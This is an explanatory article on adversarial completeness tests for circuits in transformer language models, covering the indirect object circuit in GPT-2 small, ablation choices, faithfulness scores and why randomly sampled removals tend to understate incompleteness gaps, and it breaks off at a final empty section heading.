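# Adversarial completeness tests for circuits in transformer language models

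## The circuit, the knockout and the score

An adversarial completeness test checks whether an explanation of a language model's behaviour leaves anything out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow, often explain a behaviour by naming a *circuit*, a small subset of the model's components that they claim produces it. To look for omissions, the tester removes the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, and searches for the removal that makes the two behave most differently. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test along with a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but its circuit is still the usual worked example.

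### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. For each position, it carries a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

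Two kinds of component write to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at one position and has no access to the others. An *attention head* moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. One calculation inside the head determines which tokens it reads from, and a separate one determines what it copies. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP, for a total of 144 heads. The heads within a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output to the stream, so an experimenter can remove one without changing the others in that layer. Heads in later layers read the altered stream, so they may behave differently.

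This structure lets one draw the full model, M, as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. A circuit, C, is a subgraph of M, and the rest of M is its complement. Wang and colleagues use finer nodes, each of which is one head at one token position. Their circuit includes 26 heads, which make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs when each is counted only at the positions where it matters.

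### The indirect object task

In the task Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, who appears twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, with either name first. Every name, place and object is a single token, so that positions line up across prompts from the same template.

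Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. The *logit difference* is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. For GPT-2 small, it averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as the wrong one, and the correct name has the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. But the model gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names and doesn't measure how much probability goes to other words.

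### The 26 heads

One way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to find heads that do something like this, and sorted them into seven functional classes, groups of heads that do the same job. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. The position is the token in the example sentence where the head's output belongs to the circuit.

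| Class | Heads | Position | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Look back to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
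| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Attend to a name and write against it, lowering its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

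The class labels in the table are approximate. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their classes. The backup heads, which they found only after knocking out the regular name movers, are a mixed group: four behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

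The negative name movers look odd in a circuit for getting the answer right, because the task score would be higher without them. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge the model's predictions and so limit its loss when it is wrong. An account of the model still has to include them, because they are part of what it does on these prompts.

The table contains no MLPs because Wang and colleagues never removed one when they tested the circuit. They also left layer norms (which rescale the stream before a component reads it) and embeddings in place. Focusing on heads is reasonable because only they move information between tokens, which is most of what this task requires. But in a side experiment, knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any one of the later MLPs had little effect, but knocking out all the later ones together lowered the logit difference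 to −1.1. The claim about the circuit therefore covers only which heads matter while every MLP stays in place, so a completeness test on the same terms can find missing heads but not missing MLPs.

### Running the circuit alone

To run a circuit alone, one runs the full model with the circuit's complement switched off, because the circuit is not a separate program. A *knockout* switches a component off by replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the task, and the hard part is choosing that value.

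Wang and colleagues used *mean ablation*, which replaces an output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts keep the sentence templates but use three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer to find. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the full model on the three-name prompts and record what every head writes at every position.
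2. Average those outputs separately for each template.
3. Run the model on an indirect object prompt. Wherever a head-position pair lies outside the circuit, overwrite its output with the stored average for that template.
4. Let everything else compute as usual from the altered stream, and read off the logits of the two names.

The averages come from prompts with three different names because averages over the task's own prompts would still contain the information that some name occurs twice, which is half the solution. An early version of the analysis made this mistake. Each template has its own averages because averaging across templates would mix grammatical roles, since the fifth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another.

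Other replacement values are possible. To compare them, we can write a head's output on prompt x as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average over the reference set and δ(x) is the part specific to x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits the output this way.

- **Zero ablation** puts 0 in place of the output, and so removes both μ and δ(x).
- **Mean ablation** puts in μ, and so removes only δ(x).
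- **Resample ablation** puts in μ + δ(x′), the head's output on some other prompt x′.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in models of 410 million parameters and up whose accuracy fell below 0.4% under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, circuit accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the models tested. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges that zero is arbitrary but still uses it for the main experiments, and repeats them with means as a check.

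Resampling, by contrast, gives later components an output that the head actually produces on some prompt, but that output carries information about the wrong names and can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Variengien, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later judged resampling more destructive than mean ablation on this circuit.

There is no single right choice of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) argues that the ablation partly defines the task. On the three-name prompts, a name is still the natural next word, so the averages preserve the information that the next word should be a name. Under mean ablation, the circuit therefore only needs to determine which name. Under zero ablation, the correct circuit would be larger, because it would also have to include the components that make the model predict a name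 at all.

### Faithfulness

The score of a circuit, F(C), is its logit difference averaged over the task's prompts while the complement is knocked out:

F(C) = E[logit of the correct name − logit of the wrong name]

F(M) is the same average for the full model, 3.56. *Faithfulness* is how closely F(C) matches F(M), and Wang and colleagues measure it by the absolute difference |F(M) − F(C)|. For the 26 heads the difference is 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score, so the circuit alone keeps 87% of that score.

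The difference has to be absolute because a circuit can also score higher than the full model. Removing the two negative name movers from the circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's, so the circuit does the task better but matches the model less closely. The 189-head circuit in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also scores higher than the intact model, whether the remaining heads are replaced using mean or resample ablation.

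The 87% figure is less reliable than its two digits suggest. An appendix table in *Interpretability in the Wild* lists the untouched circuit's score as 2.62, which would be 74% of the model's, whereas the headline figure implies 3.10. Miller and colleagues found that the percentage changes with nearly every detail of the method. It rises with the number of three-name prompts behind each average, and it is higher for prompts that name the subject first. It goes well over 100% if one cuts the edges outside the circuit and not just the heads. The blog version of their work, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reproduced the published number with only about four prompts per average. It suggests that an average over so few prompts keeps traces of particular names, which pull the model towards wrong answers.

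The 87% figure is also a ratio of two averages, and few individual prompts score close to it. Some exceed 10,000%, as one would expect when the denominator, the full model's logit difference, is close to zero. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) retested the same 26 heads and reported scores of 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling. Zero on that scale is the score with every head knocked out, so 0.956 is not directly comparable with 87%, but the drop between the two ablations is large on any scale.

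Even if the circuit roughly matches the model under mean ablation, there are reasons to doubt that it is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup heads, no negative heads and only some of the induction and duplicate token heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the larger circuit, which has twice as many heads. The smaller circuit was more faithful despite missing more heads, so faithfulness does not measure completeness.

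Zhang and colleagues found that on prompts GPT-2 small gets right, the 26-head circuit under mean ablation chooses the same name as the model 99.5% of the time. On prompts the model gets wrong, the circuit repeats the error only 15.2% of the time and otherwise gives the correct name. These errors make up less than 1% of prompts, so they barely affect the average logit difference. When Zhang and colleagues restored the outputs of 63 further head-position pairs, the share of errors reproduced on fresh prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on other prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points. The circuit had therefore left out outputs that influence the model's choice of name.

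Matching behaviour is weak evidence about mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on the indirect object task, but the smallest set of heads that carries the answer has three in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others.

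Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the model when all of the circuit's heads are intact. A circuit that matches under those conditions may still be missing components.

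## Stating the test: remove the same parts from circuit and model

To look for missing components, Wang and colleagues damage the circuit and the full model in the same way and compare them again. Choose a set K of components inside the circuit C, knock it out of both, and score what is left. The circuit is complete if the *incompleteness score*

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every K inside C. The backslash means "without", so F(C \ K) is the score of the circuit without K. The removed subset K can be empty, in which case the score is the faithfulness gap, and it can also be the whole circuit.

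Testing each K takes two runs over the prompts. The tester knocks out K alone to measure F(M \ K), and knocks out K and every part of the model outside C to measure F(C \ K).

The definition sets no threshold for "small". It also covers every subset of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 subsets, about 67 million, so testers only try a selection. One removal with a large gap shows that the circuit is incomplete, but small gaps on the removals tried so far don't rule out a large gap on an untested subset.

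Later papers use the criterion in the same form. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applies it to a circuit in Llama-7B that tracks entities in a text, with accuracy as the task score. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) returns to the indirect object task and knocks out one functional class of heads at a time.

### Two routes to the same answer

Wang and colleagues motivate the criterion with a model that has two routes to the right answer, either of which is enough. Suppose the model scores 1 if at least one route works and 0 if neither does. A researcher finds the first route and proposes it as the circuit.

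| Removed subset K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The first route | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With nothing removed, the circuit matches the model exactly, so its faithfulness is perfect even though it lacks the second of the model's two routes to the answer. Removing the first route from both leaves the circuit with no route, while the model still gets the answer through the second. Removing a single link of the first route would produce the same gap, because each route needs all its links. A circuit that held both routes would match the model whatever the tester removed.

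Here K is the entire circuit, a removal that later work turned into a test of its own.

### What the score measures

The two runs differ only in whether the complement is present, so the incompleteness score is the effect of removing the complement from a model that already lacks K.

It helps to keep the sign:

D(K) = F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)

If D(K) is positive, the complement raises the score once K is gone, and if it is negative, the complement lowers it. With K empty, D(∅) is the signed faithfulness gap, 0.46 for the 26 heads. To see what a removal adds to that, subtract one from the other and regroup the terms:

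D(K) − D(∅) = [F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)] − [F(M) − F(C)]

= [F(C) − F(C \ K)] − [F(M) − F(M \ K)]

The first bracket in the last line is how much the circuit loses when K is removed, and the second is how much the model loses. In the two-route example, the circuit loses 1 and the model loses nothing, so the difference is 1.

If F is additive, meaning that each component contributes a fixed amount to the score whatever else is present, then removing K changes the scores of the circuit and the model by the same amount. D(K) therefore equals D(∅) for every K, and testing all 67 million removals would reveal nothing beyond the faithfulness gap.

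D(K) is also constant under the weaker assumption that the score is the sum of an amount from the circuit and an amount from the complement, even if components interact within each. The circuit's amount is the same in both runs, so it cancels, leaving a difference that does not depend on K. Beyond faithfulness, the test therefore detects only interactions between the circuit and its complement.

Not all such interactions need a removal to reveal them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the ways in which components combine into three kinds of gate, which they call AND, OR and ADDER. Take a circuit that contains component a and leaves out its partner b:

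| How a and b combine | D(∅) | D({a}) |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the score is 1 only if both are present | 1 | 0 |
| OR: the score is 1 if either is present | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER: each adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Testing faithfulness alone is enough to reveal the missing partner in an AND or ADDER gate. The OR gate is the only one of the three where the gap stays at zero until the tester removes a. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the smallest faithful circuit needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. A search for small, faithful circuits will therefore tend to discard OR partners, which the completeness test is good at finding.

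Chen and colleagues found all three patterns in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Removing one edge of an OR gate barely changed the output. Removing two edges of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, but for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. ADDER gates also contributed significantly more to the output than the other two kinds, which suggests that the faithfulness gap alone would expose many of the larger omissions. The sorting is approximate because Chen and colleagues classify an edge by which of two search procedures finds it. If one procedure keeps more edges than the other, some ADDER edges are mislabeled.

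Scores in an appendix by Wang and colleagues show that the effects of the three duplicate token heads partly overlap. With all three knocked out, the circuit scores 0.60. Restoring only head 0.1 raises the score by 1.30, only 0.10 by 1.06, and only 3.0 by 0.45. These gains add up to 2.81, but restoring all three together raises the score by only 2.02. Because all three heads are in the circuit, the overlap is present in both runs. If the researchers had overlooked one of them, the overlap would have been between the circuit and its complement, and removing heads could have exposed it.

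### A backup node

In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin argue that the formal criterion doesn't always match the plain meaning of "complete". They use two toy models in which knocking out a node sets its output to zero.

In the first, the task has two halves, each worth 0.5. Node A does one half. Node B₁ does the other, and while it is active it suppresses B₂, which could do the same job. Knock out B₁, and B₂ takes over. The circuit {A, B₁} contains everything that the intact model uses:

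| Removed subset K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The circuit fails the test because it lacks B₂, so a circuit must contain every backup to be complete. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin accept that this requirement is debatable.

The circuit {A, B₂} is also perfectly faithful, although B₂ does nothing in the intact model. Running that circuit alone means knocking out B₁, which switches B₂ on. A circuit can therefore be faithful even though it relies on a component that the model doesn't normally use.

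Their first objection is that completeness includes faithfulness as the special case where K is empty. A circuit with a bad faithfulness score therefore also gets a bad completeness score, which gives no further guidance on how to improve the circuit. In the toy model, {B₁, B₂} fails only because it can't do A's half of the task, and the faithfulness score already showed that. They would prefer criteria that measure separate things.

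It is better to report both the faithfulness gap, D(∅), and the largest change from it than to report only the difference D(K) − D(∅). For {B₁, B₂}, D(K) is 0.5 whatever the tester removes, so the difference is zero for every K, and a circuit that can do only half the task would pass. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin mention the same problem: a "relative" version of completeness lists clearly incomplete circuits as complete. Reporting both numbers also makes the overlap between the two criteria harmless, since a reader can see how much of a large incompleteness score was there before any removal.

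### A constant pair

In the second toy model, node A does the whole task by itself. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the output node adds up all three. The constants cancel, so the full model scores 1, and so does A alone. If only one constant is present, the sum is wrong and the score is 0. Consider the circuit {A, +1}:

| Removed subset K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
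| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This circuit is incomplete, but deleting its +1 node makes it complete, because the remaining circuit {A} matches the model both with nothing removed and with A removed. This is a strange property for a completeness criterion to have.

Still, {A, +1} does omit the −1 that cancels its +1, and adding −1 would also have closed the gap. The test detects that the circuit and model differ, but there may be more than one way to make them agree. The criterion does not favour the repair that gives the smaller circuit, because it does not penalise extra components. Even the full model passes as a circuit of itself, since its complement is empty.

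To keep circuits small, Wang and colleagues add a separate criterion called minimality, which requires that removing any given component noticeably change the score after some set of other components has been removed. The constant pair also passes this test. Removing either constant from {A, −1, +1} ruins the score, so each looks necessary, although the two together do nothing. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin conclude that minimality should apply to groups of nodes as well as single nodes.

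The example also depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation would replace each constant with itself, so knocking out either one would change nothing and {A, +1} would have no gap. The post claims that the example survives if the pair is not perfectly constant. Under mean ablation, that holds when the two outputs vary from prompt to prompt and their variations cancel. Replacing one output with its average then leaves the other's variation uncancelled, and the size of the gap depends on the size of that variation.

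The second objection is that the test only removes components from the circuit, when its purpose seems to be finding out what to add. The derivation of D(K) resolves most of this objection. M \ K is C \ K with the whole complement restored, so every comparison already tests the effect of adding components. Removing K first makes the addition informative. In the two-route model, adding the second route to the intact circuit leaves the score at 1, and the addition has a visible effect only after the first route is removed.

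But the test restores all the components outside the circuit at once. A large gap therefore doesn't identify which of them is responsible, and the gap can be small even if some of them have an effect.

### Omissions that cancel

Suppose a model's score is

F = 3c + p − n

where each letter is 1 if that component is present and 0 if it is knocked out. The proposed circuit contains only c. The full model scores 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and so does the circuit. The only other possible removal is c itself, after which both score 0. The gap is zero for every K, so the circuit is complete by the formal criterion.

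But p and n both affect the output. Knocking p out of the model lowers its score by a third, to 2, and knocking out n raises it by a third, to 4. No search over K can find either of them, because K contains only circuit components and the complement is always either entirely present or entirely removed. To find them, a tester has to remove parts of the complement while keeping the rest of the model in place, which the criterion doesn't require.

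The gap stays at zero only if the omissions still cancel after every removal, and in a real model they may not. The naive 13-head circuit lacks the negative name movers and the backups, yet it closely matches the full model when nothing is removed. Knocking both negative name movers out of the 26-head circuit raises its score by 1.45, so leaving them out of the naive circuit should push its score well above the model's. Since the two scores are close, leaving out the other heads presumably lowers the naive circuit's score by about as much.

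This balance disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole functional classes from both the naive circuit and the full model. The full model then scored much higher than the circuit. Heads outside the circuit change what they do after some removals. When the three name movers are removed from the full model, the backup heads do more of the copying and the negative heads lower the score less. One negative head, 10.7, even starts to raise it.

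### Averages over prompts

Errors can also cancel across prompts, because F is an average. For example, if after some removal the model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit has 5 on one and 1 on the other, both average 3. The incompleteness score is then 0, although the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt.

The remedy is to take the absolute value before averaging. Let f(C \ K; x) be the damaged circuit's logit difference on prompt x, and likewise for the model. The per-prompt gap is

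E[ |f(C \ K; x) − f(M \ K; x)| ]

where E is the average over prompts. It comes to 2 in the example. It can never be smaller than the incompleteness score, and it is zero only if circuit and model match on every prompt.

The difference matters for the 26 heads. When Miller and colleagues computed faithfulness for each prompt, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. They warn that when a circuit's scores vary this much, its average is at least partly the result of scores far above 100% on some prompts offsetting scores below zero on others. They encourage researchers to check the worst case as well as the average.

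Per-prompt gaps should be reported in logits, not as percentages of the model's score. Miller and colleagues found that calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure than dividing one average by the other. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) helps explain why some percentages are extreme. It studied GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, selecting a separate circuit for each prompt and measuring its error as a fraction of the model's behaviour, here a difference in probabilities. On one prompt, the error rose from 0.267 with 31 edges to around 80 as the circuit grew, although adding edges should reduce the error.

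The huge values came mostly from prompts where the model's own preference was close to zero, and the absolute error on those prompts tended to be small. Wu and colleagues saw the same trends on the indirect object task and in a second model, Pythia-160M. They also found that the absolute error tends to grow with the strength of the model's preference, so averaging absolute errors gives the most weight to prompts where that preference is strongest.

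A stricter comparison uses the whole output distribution. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so differences on separate prompts can't cancel out in the average. Across the million pairs formed from 1,000 indirect object prompts and 1,000 prompts that supplied the replacement activations, the divergence between circuit and model averaged 5.15 and ranged from 0.03 to 14.64.

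The worst cases often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit act only in these contexts. If so, they are missing components in the ordinary sense, and an average over all prompts could easily hide them. But a large KL divergence doesn't by itself refute the circuit, which is supposed to account only for the choice between two names. The divergence covers every word in the vocabulary, and the replacement prompts could differ from the original in place and object as well as names.

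The score in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* avoids cancellation more simply, by recording whether the circuit picks the same name as the model on each prompt, so disagreements in opposite directions both count. But it doesn't measure the size of the logit difference. A removal could cut the circuit's logit difference from 3 to 0.1 and leave the model's at 3 without changing the score.

These studies compared the intact circuit with the intact model, but a tester can compute the same per-prompt scores after removing any set of parts from both, and report a high percentile alongside the mean. Estimating that percentile takes a fair number of prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that 1,282 independent samples give a 95% chance that the 96th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile.

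The choice of score also affects which removals a search will find. If a removal makes the circuit score higher than the model on half the prompts and lower by the same amount on the other half, the average gap is zero, and a search that maximises that gap will miss that removal.

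## Choosing subsets at random or by function, and why random ones understate the gap

Testing every subset K of the 26-head indirect object circuit would take 134 million runs over the prompts, two for each subset. Wang and colleagues picked subsets in three ways: at random, by functional class, and with a greedy search. The first two methods require far fewer runs than a search, and many later studies use only those. But Wang and colleagues found only small gaps with them, and large ones with the greedy search. Simple probability explains why random draws in particular are likely to miss a gap.

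### Two cheap ways to choose K

A tester can draw K uniformly from the subsets of C by flipping a fair coin for each component and removing the component if the coin lands tails. Wang and colleagues made ten draws, which takes 20 runs over the prompts. The tester doesn't need to know what any component does, so the method also works on a circuit that an algorithm found and nobody has labelled.

Random draws are good at finding omissions so large that almost any damage reveals them, like those of the naive 13-head circuit.

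The other method is to set K to one functional class, such as all three name movers. With seven classes, that takes 14 runs. As in the two-route example, the full model may have other heads that can fill in, so removing a class is likely to reveal substitutes missing from the circuit, but only for jobs the researcher has already identified. The method depends on the researcher having grouped the heads correctly, and it can't detect a gap that appears only when heads from two classes are removed together, or when only part of a class is removed.

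*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* shows that a related set of heads can matter much more than a random set of the same size. The task is to label a sentence after seeing labelled examples in the prompt, and the score is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. In Llama-3.2-3B, knocking out each of 288 heads separately never changed the score by more than 0.12. Knocking out together the 24 heads that had seemed to hold the score down raised it by 1.90, while knocking out 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by only 0.12. A random set of that size would contain, on average, only two of the first 24 heads.

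These removals were made only from the full model, so they don't measure completeness. But they show that a set can have a large effect even if its members have almost none individually, and that random sampling is unlikely to select such a set.

### Why a uniform draw misses gaps

One reason random subsets understate the gap is that they are usually larger than the sets the greedy search later found, which had between four and seven heads. With 26 heads, a uniform draw removes 13 on average, and two-thirds of all subsets contain between 11 and 15. Only 971,712 of the 67,108,864 subsets, or 1.4%, have seven heads or fewer. Ten uniform draws have about a 14% chance of including at least one subset that small, and it would also have to contain the right heads.

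This matters because a larger subset that contains the right heads often won't show the gap. A missing component makes a difference only if the components it depends on still work, so the subset has to remove some heads and leave others in place.

Suppose Wang and colleagues had proposed their circuit without the eight backup heads. Even with the three name movers removed, the backups presumably still need the four S-inhibition heads to avoid the wrong name. If the gap appears only when all three name movers are removed and all four S-inhibition heads are kept, a draw that removes each head independently with probability 1/2 has a 1 in 2⁷ = 128 chance of showing it. A tester would need about 380 draws for a 95% chance of seeing the gap, but would see it on the first attempt by removing the name movers as a class.

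If r particular heads must be removed and s others kept, a uniformly random subset meets both conditions with probability 2^−(r+s). Drawing at least one such subset with 95% probability takes about 3 × 2^(r+s) draws, unless r + s is very small.

| Heads that must go | Heads that must stay | Draws that show the gap | Chance of seeing it in ten draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
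| 1 | 0 | 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 in 8 | 74% | 23 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 in 128 | 7.5% | 382 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 in 8,192 | 0.1% | about 24,500 |

These figures are based on the assumption that removing a subset reveals either all of a gap or none of it. In a real model, removing two of the three name movers might reveal part of it, and so might several other combinations. The table therefore describes a hard case, which is the kind an adversarial test is meant to handle.

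The third problem is saturation. Removing half of a circuit usually breaks both the circuit and the model, so both score low and the gap between them is small. If both scores lie between 0 and 0.3, for example, the gap can't exceed 0.3.

In an appendix table, Wang and colleagues report a logit difference of 2.62 for the full indirect object circuit. It falls to 1.31 without the previous token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads, 0.60 without the duplicate token heads and 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads. Removing any one of these four classes therefore reduces the logit difference by at least half. A subset drawn uniformly at random removes at least one of them completely 42% of the time, and it usually removes parts of the others too.

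Removing a whole class of heads can also hide what the circuit is missing. Once the S-inhibition heads are removed, the circuit has almost no preference between the names, so the full model can differ much from it only if heads outside the circuit can supply the missing signal. This removal will not reveal a missing backup for a later step.

### What a few clean draws rule out

Suppose ten subsets drawn uniformly at random all give gaps below the tester's threshold. If a share p of all subsets had gaps above it, the chance of missing them in all ten draws would be (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches 26%. At 95% confidence, this result is therefore compatible with failures in about a quarter of the subsets, or 17 million of them.

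More draws lower this limit slowly. It takes 59 draws without a failure to reach 5%, and 299 to reach 1%. Even a million such draws would be consistent with about 200 failing subsets, and the definition of completeness allows none. The limit also applies only to the share of subsets that fail, not to the size of the gap, so a circuit could pass 99% of removals and have a very large gap on the rest.

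Reporting the mean gap makes the problem worse. If 19 draws have a gap of 0.02 and one has a gap of 0.50, the mean is 0.044, which looks harmless even though the draw at 0.50 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

### Entity tracking in three larger models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, applied both low-compute methods to much larger circuits and published the scores side by side. In its task, the prompt lists the contents of seven boxes (e.g. "The apple is in Box F") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The task score is accuracy over 500 prompts, and guessing among the seven objects would give 0.14. The paper knocks out attention heads by mean ablation and leaves every MLP in place.

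The study compares Llama-7B with fine-tuned versions of it. Two of these, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were fine-tuned on arithmetic. Goat-7B was trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and FLoat-7B was trained without it. Both track entities more accurately than Llama-7B (0.82 against 0.66).

Prakash and colleagues found a circuit in each of the three models by tracing influence back from the output. The circuits have 72 heads in Llama-7B and 175 in each of the other two, counting each head once for every position where it matters. The heads fall into four groups. Group A fetches the name of the object, Group B passes on the position of the right object in the list, and Group C detects that position. Group D reads the structure of the sentence, though its exact role is unclear.

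To test completeness, they removed random subsets, 10 for Llama-7B and 20 for each of the other models, and also removed each group in turn. Each cell in the table gives the full model's accuracy, the circuit's accuracy and the gap between them. The random row gives averages over the draws.

| Removed subset K | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.66, 0.66, **0.00** | 0.82, 0.81, **0.01** | 0.82, 0.82, **0.00** |
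| Random subsets | 0.11, 0.00, **0.10** | 0.13, 0.16, **0.06** | 0.20, 0.12, **0.09** |
| Group A (40, 68 and 68 heads) | 0.19, 0.00, **0.19** | 0.41, 0.21, **0.20** | 0.51, 0.08, **0.43** |
| Group B (7, 28 and 29 heads) | 0.23, 0.02, **0.21** | 0.13, 0.11, **0.02** | 0.15, 0.11, **0.04** |
| Group C (20, 40 and 40 heads) | 0.04, 0.02, **0.02** | 0.06, 0.11, **0.05** | 0.19, 0.07, **0.12** |
| Group D (5, 39 and 38 heads) | 0.58, 0.46, **0.12** | 0.62, 0.63, **0.01** | 0.68, 0.57, **0.11** |

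With nothing removed, all three circuits match their models almost perfectly. FLoat-7B has the largest gap after a removal. With all 68 Group A heads removed, the model still answers 51% of prompts correctly, while the circuit answers 8% correctly. This gap of 0.43 is nearly five times the average of 0.09 for random subsets.

All 20 random draws missed the problem found by removing one class, so the average doesn't conceal an exception. The standard deviation of the random gaps was 0.04, and no value in a set of 20 can be more than about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean. The largest random gap was therefore below 0.3, even allowing for rounding.

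Saturation is a likely reason. On average, the random removals left FLoat-7B with an accuracy of 0.20, not far above guessing, so the circuit had little room to score lower. Removing Group A left the model with an accuracy of 0.51. The number of heads removed doesn't explain much of this difference, since Group A's 68 heads are not far below the 88 that a coin flip for each head would remove on average. A random draw damages all four groups at once, whereas removing Group A leaves intact the heads that find and pass on the position of the object, and heads outside the circuit can apparently use that information. A uniform draw would remove all 68 Group A heads in only about three of every 10²¹ draws.

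Random averages also rank the circuits misleadingly. FLoat-7B's circuit looks slightly more complete than Llama-7B's when gaps are averaged over random removals (0.09 against 0.10), but its gap is twice as large under the worst group removal (0.43 against 0.21). Llama-7B's random gap of 0.10 is also nearly all of the accuracy the damaged model had left, which was already below the 0.14 expected from guessing, so it is not equivalent to a gap of 0.10 near the top of the scale.

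Some of the small gaps could be noise. Over 500 prompts, an accuracy near 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.015, so Goat-7B's gap of 0.02 for Group B cannot be distinguished from zero. Because the incompleteness score is an absolute difference, noise can only raise it when the true gap is zero.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that the Goat-7B and FLoat-7B circuits are almost complete except for Group A. This seems generous for FLoat-7B, whose gaps of 0.12 and 0.11 for Groups C and D are several times their standard errors. They suggest that the Group A gap may arise because the circuit lacks heads that normally help fetch the object, or because it lacks backup heads that start to do so only after a removal, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

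The way they pruned the circuits may also have contributed. Group A in FLoat-7B started with 80 heads, and they dropped 12 that added too little to the circuit's accuracy. To judge each head, they first removed up to 30% of the other heads in its group. They avoided removing whole groups at this stage because a single head might not be able to make up the loss, which is the saturation problem again. A head that matters only after most of its group is gone could have failed this pruning test, and would then have been missing from the circuit when they removed all of Group A.

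### What later studies sample

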